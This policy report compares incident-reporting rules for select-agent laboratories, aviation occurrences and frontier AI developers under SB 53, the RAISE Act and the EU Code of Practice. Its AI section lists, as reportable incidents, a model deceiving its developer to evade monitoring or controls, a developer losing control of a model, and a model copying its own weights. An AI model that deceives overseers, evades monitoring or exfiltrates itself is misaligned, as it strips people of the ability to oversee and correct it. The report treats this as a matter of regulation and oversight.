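The first notice of a theft or loss must include the name and strain of the agent, estimates of how much is missing and when it disappeared, the building and room, and the law enforcement agencies involved. For a release, the laboratory reports the time and duration, where the agent went, how many people it may have exposed, what staff have done and what danger remains. Most of this information is available within minutes, and the laboratory does not have to explain the cause at this stage.

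A completed Form 3 must follow within seven calendar days. The form, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft of a Select Agent or Toxin*, has boxes for the cause of a release, including animal bites, spills, needle sticks and failed protective equipment. It also covers infections, any internal investigation and its findings, and steps to prevent a repeat. Reactor operators have 60 days for their written reports, and Form 3 allows for its much shorter deadline by accepting "not currently known" as an answer on infections.

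A laboratory reporting a loss also enters the date of its last inventory or audit on the form. If the last count was in January and a vial is found missing in June, the loss could have happened at any time in between. The duty to notify starts at discovery, so a laboratory that rarely counts its stock can report months after a loss and still meet the deadline.

Unregistered laboratories must report too. A hospital that tests a patient's blood cannot know beforehand whether the sample contains plague, so the rules exempt it from registration if it meets certain conditions. It generally has to destroy the agent or transfer it to a registered laboratory within seven days of identifying it. Until then it must keep the agent secure and report any theft, loss or release.

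### Nine losses and 273 releases

In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program received no reports of theft, nine reports of losses and 273 reports of releases. These figures come from its tenth annual report, published in September 2025, which was still the latest listed in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* in July 2026.

One of the nine laboratories found its missing material after the programme had told the FBI. The programme attributed the other eight cases to record-keeping errors, such as someone using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. That is probably right in most cases, but the inventory would look the same if someone had taken the sample.

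The programme agreed with the laboratories that 42 of the 273 releases carried minimal or no risk of exposure. The other 231 exposed workers. After 224 of those, laboratories provided medical care such as symptom checks, blood tests or antibiotics to a total of 945 people. None of the releases led to illness, death or spread outside a laboratory. The annual report gives examples of causes, such as scratches from infected animals, equipment failures and spills, but does not count how many releases each one caused.

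Laboratories that the government had not registered to hold the agent reported 190 of the 273 releases (about 70%) and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received care (about 93%). The annual report lists one cause that helps explain this, which is that staff handle a diagnostic sample on an open bench without suitable protection and only later identify a select agent in it. Many of the people who needed care therefore probably did not know what they were handling.

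The programme also reports that since 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness or deaths among the public. This claim does not cover illness among workers, such as the brucellosis a researcher at Texas A&M University caught in 2006.

### Reporting an agent before any accident

A laboratory that finds a select agent in a sample has to report it on Form 4 within seven calendar days of identifying it, even if nobody has lost or released anything. The form has to state what became of the agent. For the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, Ebola, plague and smallpox, the laboratory must also notify the programme immediately. If the laboratory received the sample to test its own skills, the form is instead due within 90 days of receipt.

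Here, the existence of a hazard in a known place triggers a report. The programme received 1,484 such reports of diagnostic findings in 2024, more than five times the number of thefts, losses and releases combined. Unregistered laboratories sent 23% of the reports CDC received and 44% of those APHIS received. The government can relax the requirement in a widespread outbreak, and did so for avian influenza that year, when each further report would have added little information.

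Form 4 works because a laboratory can run an established test and compare the result with a list, but it covers only what is on that list. In January 2025 the government removed five agents, including three species of *Brucella*, the bacteria that cause brucellosis (Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024)). Those three species accounted for 240 of CDC's 1,391 Form 4 reports in 2024, or about 17%.

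Before the removal, one commenter told CDC that *Brucella* was the infection clinical laboratories most often reported among their staff, and predicted that hospitals would stop reporting exposures. CDC agreed that a small dose can infect someone, but replied that the disease seldom kills, rarely passes between people and responds to antibiotics. These are reasonable grounds for judging what a terrorist might want, but a less convincing reason to stop collecting data on laboratory accidents, and the same list serves both purposes. The removal will also make the 2024 figures hard to compare with those for later years.

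### Permission for restricted experiments

Some experiments could make a select agent more dangerous than the one on the list. Section 73.13 prohibits three kinds unless the government approves them first:

- deliberately giving a select agent resistance to a drug, if it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control
- deliberately making DNA that contains the genes for producing an extremely lethal select toxin
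- combining SARS-CoV, the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak, with SARS-CoV-2 in ways that transfer genes for virulence.

The second category applies to toxins for which less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight kills half the animals in a test. According to the annual report, only botulinum neurotoxin currently qualifies. The scientist must submit a written request with supporting evidence and wait for a written decision. The ban also covers possessing the product of an unapproved experiment, so a laboratory cannot avoid the ban by obtaining the organism from someone else.

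The programme received two requests in 2024 that met the definition, both for modified versions of botulinum neurotoxin, and approved both. Advance review is practical with so few requests, but the count does not include scientists who avoided these experiments because of the rule.

The government learns of an existing hazard from Form 4, while section 73.13 lets it decide whether a new one may be created. But prior approval depends on scientists knowing what they are about to make. The first two categories cover deliberate changes, and the third covers the results of deliberate manipulation. An experiment that unexpectedly makes an unlisted microbe more dangerous falls outside all three.

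### Live anthrax from Dugway

An incident at Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, exposed the weak point of a loss trigger. Dugway produced anthrax spores, the tough dormant form of the bacterium, and irradiated them to kill them. It then sent the supposedly dead spores to other laboratories to develop and test equipment for detecting biological attacks. In May 2015, a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from one of these samples and alerted CDC.

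The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, later reported that Dugway had sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories over 12 years. A Defense Department review tested 33 batches that Dugway had believed to be dead and found live spores in 17. Some people who might have been exposed took antibiotics as a precaution, and nobody is known to have fallen ill.

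None of the ordinary triggers for a report had applied during those 12 years. Nobody had stolen the samples, and Dugway had not lost them, since it knew which laboratories had them. A release is reportable on discovery, and neither Dugway nor the recipients had discovered one. The transfer rules would normally have required government approval for each shipment and a registered recipient, but the regulations exclude agents that are no longer viable. Dugway had wrongly concluded that the spores were dead, so it treated the material as exempt.

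The staff had tested for surviving spores, but such a test can easily miss a few. As an invented example, suppose ten live spores remain in a well-mixed batch and the laboratory tests 5% of it. Each spore has a 95% chance of being in the untested part, so the chance of finding none is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Testing 10% lowers this to about 35%. A batch that passes may therefore still be dangerous, even if the staff certified it as safe in good faith.

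The number of vials was right but the description of their contents was wrong, so better inventory control would not have helped. AI developers also rely on tests, so they could make the same error.

### What the Government Accountability Office concluded

In its 2016 report *High-Containment Laboratories*, the GAO tried to establish how often laboratories had failed to kill pathogens they believed were dead. The select agent programme knew of 10 incidents between 2003 and 2015. The GAO found another 11 and concluded that the true total was unknown, partly because the reporting form had no question about this kind of failure. A laboratory could report an exposure correctly without the programme learning that failed inactivation had caused it.

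In a second report, in 2017, the GAO found that the programme was not fully independent of the organisations it oversaw, because CDC and APHIS both run laboratories that handle select agents. The GAO also found that the programme had not formally assessed which activities carried the highest risk, so its inspections might not focus on them.

The government had already amended the rules in January 2017 to set detailed conditions for treating an agent as dead. A laboratory must have an inactivation procedure backed by test data, and a signed certificate must accompany any shipment. Form 3 now has a box for "inactivation failure".

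The responsible official must investigate every such failure, but must report it immediately only if the official cannot find the cause of a departure from the procedure, or if the material has already moved to another location when the failure is discovered. The Maryland laboratory's finding would meet the second condition. The laboratory does not have to report a failure that staff catch and explain on site unless it also exposes someone or counts as a release. This spares the programme many minor reports, but it also deprives it of some of the data that the GAO wanted it to have.

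These changes make the mistake less likely and ensure that anyone who notices it reports it to the programme sooner. The duty to report still starts with discovery, so it cannot help with a failure that every test has missed.

### Agents that nobody knew they had

The opposite problem is a laboratory that holds a select agent without knowing it. CDC counts at least 100 cases since 2003 in which an organisation found an agent it was not registered to possess. Many of the samples belonged to scientists who had left without handing them over. Others had labels with obsolete names or dated from research that ended decades before the regulations.

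Section 73.19 does not mention the discovery of a vial, which is neither a theft nor a loss, but the programme has used Form 3 for these cases. The instructions in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft (APHIS/CDC Form 3)* call for the laboratory to explain how it found the agent, what became of the agent and how it will prevent further discoveries.

Someone who finds an old vial may also be reluctant to report it, because unregistered possession is itself a violation that can lead to civil or criminal penalties. Quietly destroying the vial would be easier, and the programme would never know, so the count of 100 is a minimum.

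CDC's proposal of January 2024 would require anyone who finds an unregistered agent to report it immediately. The current regulation leaves the terms "loss" and "discovery" open. The proposal would define a loss as the inability to account for an agent "known to be in the individual's or entity's possession", and a discovery as the finding of an agent by someone unaware that it existed. It would also expand the definition of a release to include failures of protective equipment in the presence of an agent, and failures of containment equipment or procedures that make an escape reasonably likely. Laboratories would then have to report some precursors to an escape that they can now handle themselves.

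The government has so far adopted only the changes to the list, which took effect on 16 January 2025. These removed the five agents, moved Nipah virus into Tier 1 and doubled the conotoxin limit. The Federal Register summary of the final rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*, left the other proposals to a separate action. The new definitions were still not in Part 73 in August 2026.

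On 8 September 2026, CDC published a notice about a new Form 6 for discovered agents (Learn Laws, *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, 2026). The form would replace Form 3 for these cases and collect the same details. CDC estimates that all of the programme's paperwork would take 8,919 hours a year, 5,416 more than under the previous approval, partly because earlier estimates were too low. The public had until 9 November to comment. The notice bases the form on a duty in paragraph 73.19(c), but the regulation did not contain that paragraph in August.

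## Aviation occurrence reports and the protection of those who make them

Aircraft have approved designs, as reactors do, but the main European law on aviation reporting is based on events. EU Regulation 376/2014 defines an occurrence as a safety-related event that endangers an aircraft, its occupants or anyone else, or that could do so "if not corrected or addressed". Examples include an airliner landing safely with almost no fuel left and a mechanic finding a crack in a wing while the aircraft is in the hangar.

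Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 has applied since November 2015. It replaced a 2003 directive under which what people had to report varied by country and staff feared repercussions for reporting, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021).

### What aviation staff must report

Reporting is mandatory only if an occurrence may pose a significant risk and falls into one of four categories: flying the aircraft, its technical condition and repair, air traffic services, and airports and ground handling. A second regulation, 2015/1018, lists the individual events in five annexes. According to SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014*, an entry in an online aviation safety library, four annexes match these categories and the fifth covers gliders, balloons and other simple aircraft. Pilots therefore don't have to learn the list for air traffic controllers.

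Many of the listed events damage nothing. The pilots' list includes fatigue that could affect a crew's ability to fly safely, for example.

Some entries are plain facts, such as a collision with another aircraft. Others depend on judgement, such as a significant fault in airport equipment that "might have endangered" an aircraft. For these, the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *Occurrence Reporting* (2021) says that someone who suspects an event is reportable but is not sure should report it. Under the same guidance, someone who does not report an event because they judge that nobody was or could have been in danger has not broken the rule. The Commission wrote the guidance with EASA's help, and the CAA adopted it after the UK left the EU.

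This makes the judgement-based part of the duty hard to enforce, since a controller who does not want to report an event can usually say that it seemed harmless. The regulation partly makes up for this by requiring every organisation it covers to have a voluntary reporting system, through which anyone can report anything they see as an actual or potential hazard, whether or not it is on the list.

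### A duty on individuals

Unlike the nuclear rule, European aviation law places the duty to report first on individuals. They include pilots, mechanics and controllers, as well as engineers who design aircraft, people who certify an aircraft as fit to fly, and ground crew who fuel, load, de-ice or tow it. If the captain is physically unable to report, the duty passes to the next crew member in the chain of command. On an aircraft with one pilot, that can be the head of the cabin crew.

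The duty covers only events in which the person was directly involved. A pilot who hears about another crew's emergency over the radio does not have to report it. If two ground handlers from the same company find a piece of metal on a taxiway together, one report is enough.

People from different organisations who see the same occurrence must each report it. The UK CAA gives the example of two aircraft that collide on the ground in front of pilots from two airlines, a controller, an airport safety manager and a ground handler, all five of whom must report. This causes some duplication, but an airline cannot keep the collision quiet without the help of people it does not employ.

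Staff normally report to their own organisation. If they do not trust its system, they can report directly to the national authority or, where EASA oversees the organisation, to EASA. They should report each occurrence through only one of these channels.

### From 72 hours to three months

Suppose two airliners come too close to each other at noon on 1 March. The captain has 72 hours after becoming aware of the occurrence to report it to the airline, so the deadline is noon on 4 March. The airline then has 72 hours after learning of the occurrence to notify the national authority, or EASA if EASA certified the airline. If the captain reports at the deadline, the authority may not hear about the occurrence until noon on 7 March, six days after it happened.

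The airline must also analyse the event. If it finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority its preliminary results and any planned action within 30 days of the captain's report, in this case by 3 April. The final results are due "in principle" within three months, by 4 June. The authority can request an analysis that the airline has not sent, and must ensure that the airline does more if its response is inadequate.

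Six days is workable in aviation because the aircraft are on the ground by the time the captain files a report, and there is usually no emergency left to manage. The same delay would be far too long for a damaged reactor. A separate regulation requires those involved in an accident or serious incident to notify the accident investigators without delay.

Airlines and air traffic service providers told the Commission's evaluators that 72 hours was too short, and most industry representatives said the three-month limit was too short as well. The regulation does allow individuals more time in exceptional circumstances, for example if they have no means of sending a report.

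The 72-hour reporting period starts later for companies that design or build aircraft. EASA's *Guidance on Reporting System Compliance with Regulation (EU) 376/2014* says that it begins when they identify an unsafe condition. If an airline sends a manufacturer a cracked bracket, the 72 hours do not include the time engineers may need to work out whether the crack could spread and what would happen if the bracket broke.

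Aircraft also record data automatically, and an airline may discover from these recordings that a crew approached the runway much too fast. In that case, according to EASA, the reporting period starts when the person analysing the data detects the occurrence. The recordings are a considerable advantage because they provide evidence whether or not anyone is willing to report, although the regulation does not cover automatic monitoring.

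National authorities remove names and addresses before storing the reports, and have 30 days to pass them to a central European database. A fault that appears once in each of five countries can then be recognized as five cases of the same problem. Regulators and accident investigators have full access to the database. Airlines and manufacturers have to ask for information, and usually get details only about their own equipment or operations.

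### Grading how close it came

Every stored report must include a risk grade, which the authority checks against a common European scheme. The scheme expresses risk as a letter and a number, and authorities have had to use it since January 2023.

The letter describes the accident that could most plausibly have resulted, taking into account how many people it might have killed. It runs from A, for no likelihood of an accident, to X, for an extreme catastrophe. To get the number, an analyst reviews the safeguards between the event and that accident, such as procedures, warning systems and last-minute recovery by the crew, and adds up the weights of those that worked or were still available. The analyst then converts the total to a scale from 0 to 9, where 0 means nothing was left to prevent the accident.

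For example, two full airliners on a collision course would get an X. The number would be high if a controller noticed the problem early, while many safeguards remained, and low if the planes missed each other only because one pilot happened to look out of the window and swerved. The second case is much more serious, even though nobody is hurt in either.

The scheme is cruder than the NRC's calculations of core damage probability because its weights are fixed rather than derived from a detailed model of the particular aircraft. That is probably unavoidable when authorities have to grade hundreds of thousands of reports a year.

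### The narrower American duties

In the United States, federal regulations (49 CFR Part 830) require the operator of an aircraft to notify the NTSB immediately, by the fastest means available, of an accident or a listed serious incident. An accident involves a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft between the time people board for a flight and the time everyone has got off.

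The list of serious incidents includes:

- a fire in flight
- a failure of the flight controls
- a crew member too ill or injured to do their job
- the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays
- an airliner landing on a taxiway or the wrong runway.

Several of these can end without any damage, so the American rule also covers some near misses. But the list is short and meant for events that investigators may want to examine at once. The operator must file a written report within ten days of an accident, but after a serious incident it must file one only if the NTSB requests it.

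Under 14 CFR 21.3, a manufacturer must report to the FAA any failure, malfunction or defect that it determines has led to one of 13 listed outcomes, such as a fire caused by faulty equipment, an engine failure or a brake failure. It must also report a defect that has not yet caused trouble if the defect has left its quality system and it determines that the defect could lead to one of these outcomes. The manufacturer must report within 24 hours of making its determination.

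Airlines must separately report many mechanical faults to the FAA. The United States relies on voluntary reports for most human errors, such as when a pilot mishears an altitude but corrects the mistake in time.

### Just culture and its limits

A pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude is reporting their own mistake, and the authority would often have no other way of finding out about it. European law therefore combines the duty to report with "just culture", the rule that people are not punished for honest mistakes but can still be punished for gross negligence and wilful violations.

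The regulation protects both the person who reports and anyone the report mentions. Employers may not penalise these people on the basis of the report. The state may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach of the law that it knows about only because someone reported it. If disciplinary or administrative proceedings start for another reason, nobody may use the report against these people.

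The protection does not cover wilful misconduct. Nor does it cover a severe disregard of an obvious risk, together with a profound failure of professional responsibility, that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. A controller who confuses two similar call signs would normally be protected, but a pilot who knowingly flew drunk would not, even if he reported it. Much of the behaviour between these two cases is open to argument.

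The larger gap is in criminal law. The ban on state proceedings applies "without prejudice to applicable national criminal law", so a prosecutor may still be able to open a case. The regulation requires each country's aviation and judicial authorities to agree in advance on how to balance justice against the continued supply of safety information. The European Commission found that only seven countries had such an agreement.

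In its evaluation, the Commission also found that 11 member states had failed to designate the body that is supposed to enforce the protections, and it opened infringement cases. At an industry workshop, only 4 of 31 participants knew of such a body in their country. Although the written rules are strong, a pilot with a complaint about retaliation might have had nowhere to take it at the time. Removing names from reports does not always protect the people who make them either, since at a small airline everyone may know who was flying that day.

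Pilots nevertheless seem to trust the system more than this suggests. In an online survey of 539 pilots based in Europe, 84% trusted their airline's just culture, compared with 57% in an earlier survey of pilots based in Australia. A third of the European group admitted that they had failed to report safety information to their airline or had reported it incompletely, compared with 53% of the Australian group. European law guarantees just culture, which might explain the difference, but the two groups could differ in many other ways. A third is still a large share for pilots who have a legal duty to report and legal protection when they do.

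### Why staff still keep quiet

Fear of punishment is only one of the reasons people don't report. For *Trusting the Process*, Pierobon (2026) interviewed safety specialists about what makes people report voluntarily. Antonio Cortés, a human factors consultant, thought that believing a report would lead to action often mattered more than anything else. John Goglia, a former NTSB member, described a major airline that requires managers to give anyone who raises a concern some answer by the end of the shift, even if it is only that the safety committee has it.

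European authorities have done badly at giving feedback to people who report. At one European Commission workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to their reports after an authority received them. Authorities complained that collecting and processing the reports left them little time for analysis. A broad reporting trigger can therefore discourage reporting, because it brings in more reports than authorities can answer, and people who get no answer stop reporting.

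The share of reports that are voluntary gives a rough idea of how willing staff are to report. Jurgita Baleviciene, head of safety at Avion Express, told Pierobon that about 70 to 75% of the airline's reports were voluntary, and that some organisations receive only mandatory ones. This measure is of little use for Europe as a whole, because most countries store both kinds without distinguishing them.

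### Confidential reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller had cleared them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

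The FAA responded in 1975 with a national voluntary reporting programme. Pilots and controllers were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over them, to run the programme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 and takes reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others.

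NASA's analysts read each report submitted to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, may telephone the person who filed it for more detail, and then remove all identifying information. They alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards and put many of the reports in a public database. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes.

The FAA also will not fine someone or suspend their licence for a violation it learns of from another source, provided that they reported the event to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime or an accident, and the person must have had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record that they broke a rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* credits the NTSB with a system that offers limited immunity, but the FAA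 grants the immunity, for reports sent to NASA.

A European mandatory report and an ASRS report can describe the same kind of event but serve different purposes. The authority that receives a mandatory report can check how the airline responds. NASA, which runs ASRS, cannot order anyone to act, and once it has removed the names, nobody can ask the crew more questions. But people may tell NASA things they would leave out of a report to their employer, such as that they had been arguing in the cockpit.

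Goglia thinks organisations overrate confidentiality, because colleagues can usually guess who wrote a report and care more about the response. This is somewhat at odds with *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, which examined 2,208 voluntary reports by European commercial pilots and found that confidential reporting helped airlines learn from incidents. Opportunities to learn were especially lacking when an incident resulted from a pilot's poor decision. Such mistakes are also the most embarrassing to admit, so confidentiality may matter most for reports of them, which are the hardest to get.

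### Whether reports prevent accidents

The near miss at Dulles shows that a shared report might have prevented an accident, but it is much harder to show that a reporting law lowers the accident rate.

The Commission's evaluation is the most direct attempt to measure the effect of Regulation 376/2014. It used an interrupted time series, in which analysts projected the trend from before the rule (2009 to 2015) forward to 2019 and compared the projection with what happened. The model accounted for other factors, such as air traffic growth.

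The central database received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019, an increase of about 45%, which was more than the model predicted. The reports were also about 10% more complete. People were probably reporting more of what happened, since the accident figures show no sign that flying had become more dangerous.

The European Commission also cites a fall in the accident rate from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect. But the rate had been falling since 2014, and the regulation applied only from late 2015. There was no comparison group of similar countries without the law. Many airlines already had to run safety management systems that collected and analysed reports, and aircraft and training were improving at the same time. Serious accidents are also so rare that a few can change the rate.

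The evaluation concludes that "no firm conclusions can be drawn" on whether the regulation achieved its aim of reducing accidents, but says in the same passage that the regulation contributed to some extent. The first statement fits the evidence better. The European Commission's news item on the evaluation, *Aviation safety* (2021), reported only the favourable part, saying that the regulation had contributed to an overall improvement in safety.

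The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021) credits voluntary reports with contributing significantly to the good American safety record. This is plausible, since airlines change training and procedures in response to them, but it is impossible to separate their effect from that of other improvements using the safety record alone.

The costs are easier to estimate than the benefits. The evaluation puts them at about €15.3 million for the industry in 2018 and €7.7 million a year for national authorities, or very roughly €80 per report. It calculates that benefits were 1.14 times costs and describes this as "considerably more benefits than costs", but a 14% margin is small when the main benefit is so uncertain. However, a single airliner crash can kill hundreds of people, so the system would not have to prevent many to justify €23 million a year.

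Nobody knows how many occurrences still go unreported. In the evaluators' survey of people in the field, 45 of 71 thought that the system collected all occurrences that endangered safety or could do so. National authorities were the largest group of respondents, and industry representatives were more doubtful. The 2,208 pilot reports have a related weakness, because they omit events that nobody reported. *The California Report* notes that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, and suggests that reporting works better when people share an interest in the risk or have some protection. Pilots have some protection, and they share an interest in the risk because they are on the aircraft.

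### The missing alert on the 737 MAX

That shared interest is weaker for a manufacturer, because reporting a defect may force it to pay for a repair or delay deliveries. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of requiring a company to report a defect only if the company thinks it matters.

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. An "AOA disagree" alert in the cockpit was supposed to warn the pilots when the two readings differed too much. Boeing meant the alert to be standard on every MAX, but because of a software error it worked only if the airline had also bought an optional display of the angle. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee, published in 2020, about 80% of the aircraft had no working alert.

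Boeing discovered that the alert was missing in August 2017, a few months after the first deliveries. An internal review concluded that its absence did not affect safety, and the company planned to correct it in a software update three years later. Meanwhile Boeing kept delivering the aircraft and did not tell the FAA or the airlines, whose manuals described an alert that most of their aircraft did not have.

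On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A wrongly calibrated sensor had caused an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. The same sensor had caused trouble on the previous flight, but an alert that would have pointed to the fault did not appear. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the missing alert as a contributing factor because the crew could not record it, which left the mechanics without a clue to the faulty sensor.

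Boeing told the FAA about the alert in November 2018, about 15 months after discovering the error. Section 21.3 had not clearly required it to report earlier. A missing alert is not one of the 13 outcomes, and a manufacturer must report a defect that might lead to one of them only if it determines that the defect could do so. Boeing had decided that the defect was harmless, so the 24-hour reporting period never started. The European rule has much the same weakness, since a manufacturer's 72 hours begin only when it identifies an unsafe condition.

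A report in 2017 would have given the FAA a chance to disagree that the missing alert was low risk, and could have led it to warn airlines not to rely on the alert. The FAA might still have agreed, since it also rated the risk as low when it reviewed the matter after the crash. The automatic system that pushed the nose down was a far more important cause of the crash, and a working alert would not have switched it off.

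In July 2019 the FAA's acting head told the committee that safety rules had not required the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design it had to work on every aircraft. The fault was therefore a clear departure from the approved design, similar to the departures that nuclear plants report. A duty to report every such departure would have applied in August 2017, whatever Boeing thought of the risk. It would also have produced reports of many trivial defects, as the NRC's old "outside the design basis" trigger did. A narrower rule could require manufacturers to report any known failure of a cockpit warning in the approved design, without first having to decide whether the failure was dangerous.

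## What frontier AI developers must report today

Boeing could choose not to report the missing alert because the rule let it decide whether the defect was dangerous. AI reporting laws mostly set a higher threshold, usually requiring a developer to report an incident within days only if someone has been hurt. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

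### California's four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A developer must report any "critical safety incident", which can be one of four things:

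- Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

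A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

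Under SB 53, the first three kinds of incident must be reported only if they cause actual harm. A developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody has yet been injured. A laboratory, by contrast, must report a missing vial of anthrax even if it has since found the vial. The American rule on aircraft accidents is also broader than SB 53, since it covers fires in flight and landings on the wrong runway even when nobody is hurt.

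The fourth kind covers a precursor, so a developer may have to report that a model hid its actions from the software that monitors it even if no harm has followed. But the developer must first conclude that the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer that considers the deception harmless does not have to report it. The aviation rule on defects has much the same weakness.

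### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

The developer must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The emergency deadline applies only if an event already counts as a critical safety incident. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and the developer learns they plan to use the model in an attack the next day. Because nobody has been hurt, on a literal reading the theft is not yet a critical safety incident and neither deadline has started. The developer would presumably call the police, but SB 53 does not require it to.

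The report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later, but the law does not require amendments or an analysis of the cause. A nuclear plant, by contrast, must explain the cause and its corrective measures within 60 days if the event requires a written report.

Members of the public can submit reports too. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, and from January 2027 it must publish anonymised totals each year for the legislature and governor. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report incidents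 but faces no fine under that section for failing to do so.

### What California took from other industries

SB 53's legislative findings cite the California Report on Frontier AI Policy of June 2025, which discusses incident reporting in aviation and medicine. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill was meant to carry out that report's recommendations. When the analysis was written, the bill's threshold for a catastrophe was more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. The final text lowered it to more than 50.

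SB 53 does not mention aviation or any other industry with a reporting system. It requires companies to report to a government office and gives them confidentiality, but it omits most of the features that make aviation's system useful for learning. Because the law mostly requires reports only after deaths or injuries, it will produce far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that European aviation authorities receive each year, and the first annual totals may be too small to show any pattern.

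The other rules are less closely connected to the three industries. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, compares the European approach to data breach notification, where a report does not automatically lead to sanctions. This similarity may explain why the European deadlines are set in days and depend on when a company becomes aware of an incident.

### New York's shorter deadline

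New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, reached its final form on 27 March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to the version she had approved in December. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendments aligned several key definitions with California's and gave rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can therefore still settle some details.

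Developers will report critical safety incidents to this office. The act, as quoted by IRMI, requires the same four pieces of information as California does. The revenue threshold for a large developer is also the same. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for any later one.

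New York's deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but the clock may start later. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) described it as starting when the company determines that an incident has occurred. That article predates the final amendments, which kept the 72-hour rule, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

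If a developer discovers an incident on 1 March, its California report is due by 16 March. If its lawyers take until 12 March to decide that the incident qualifies, its New York report would be due on 15 March, only a day earlier. A company that decides quickly would have to report to New York long before its California deadline.

### The European Union's graded deadlines

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. One is to report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. The Act sets no deadline in days.

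A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the number. Its section on incidents is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text. Companies that sign the Code agree to send an initial report within:

- two days of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of model weights by an outsider or by the model itself
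- ten days of a death
- 15 days of serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

Each deadline starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the event, even indirectly, counts as awareness. If a power station fails on Monday and the developer first suspects on Thursday that its model helped the attackers, the report is due on Saturday.

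Developers have five times as long to report a death as to report a disruption of infrastructure. The deadlines make more sense as a measure of how soon the authorities might have to act than as a measure of severity, since a failed power grid could endanger people for as long as it is down. The NRC uses similar reasoning to separate events that must be reported within four hours from those that must be reported within eight.

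The initial report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report, which includes a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of resolution. The company counts an incident as resolved once it has taken corrective measures, so a slow repair delays the final report. A nuclear plant's 60-day deadline runs from discovery, regardless of how long repairs take.

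The Code gives companies five days to report stolen weights, but it also says that the AI Act's definitions take precedence over its own, and the Act defines a serious incident by its harmful results. A company could argue that a theft that has not yet caused harm is not a serious incident. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open.

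The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company must report what it knows about near misses only if they seem connected to a serious incident that it is already reporting, so a developer with 50 near misses and no serious incident need not send a report under this part of the Code.

### Reports that do not depend on harm

Some reporting duties apply before anyone has been hurt. A risk assessment, a release or the size of a model triggers them, and most do not require prompt reporting.

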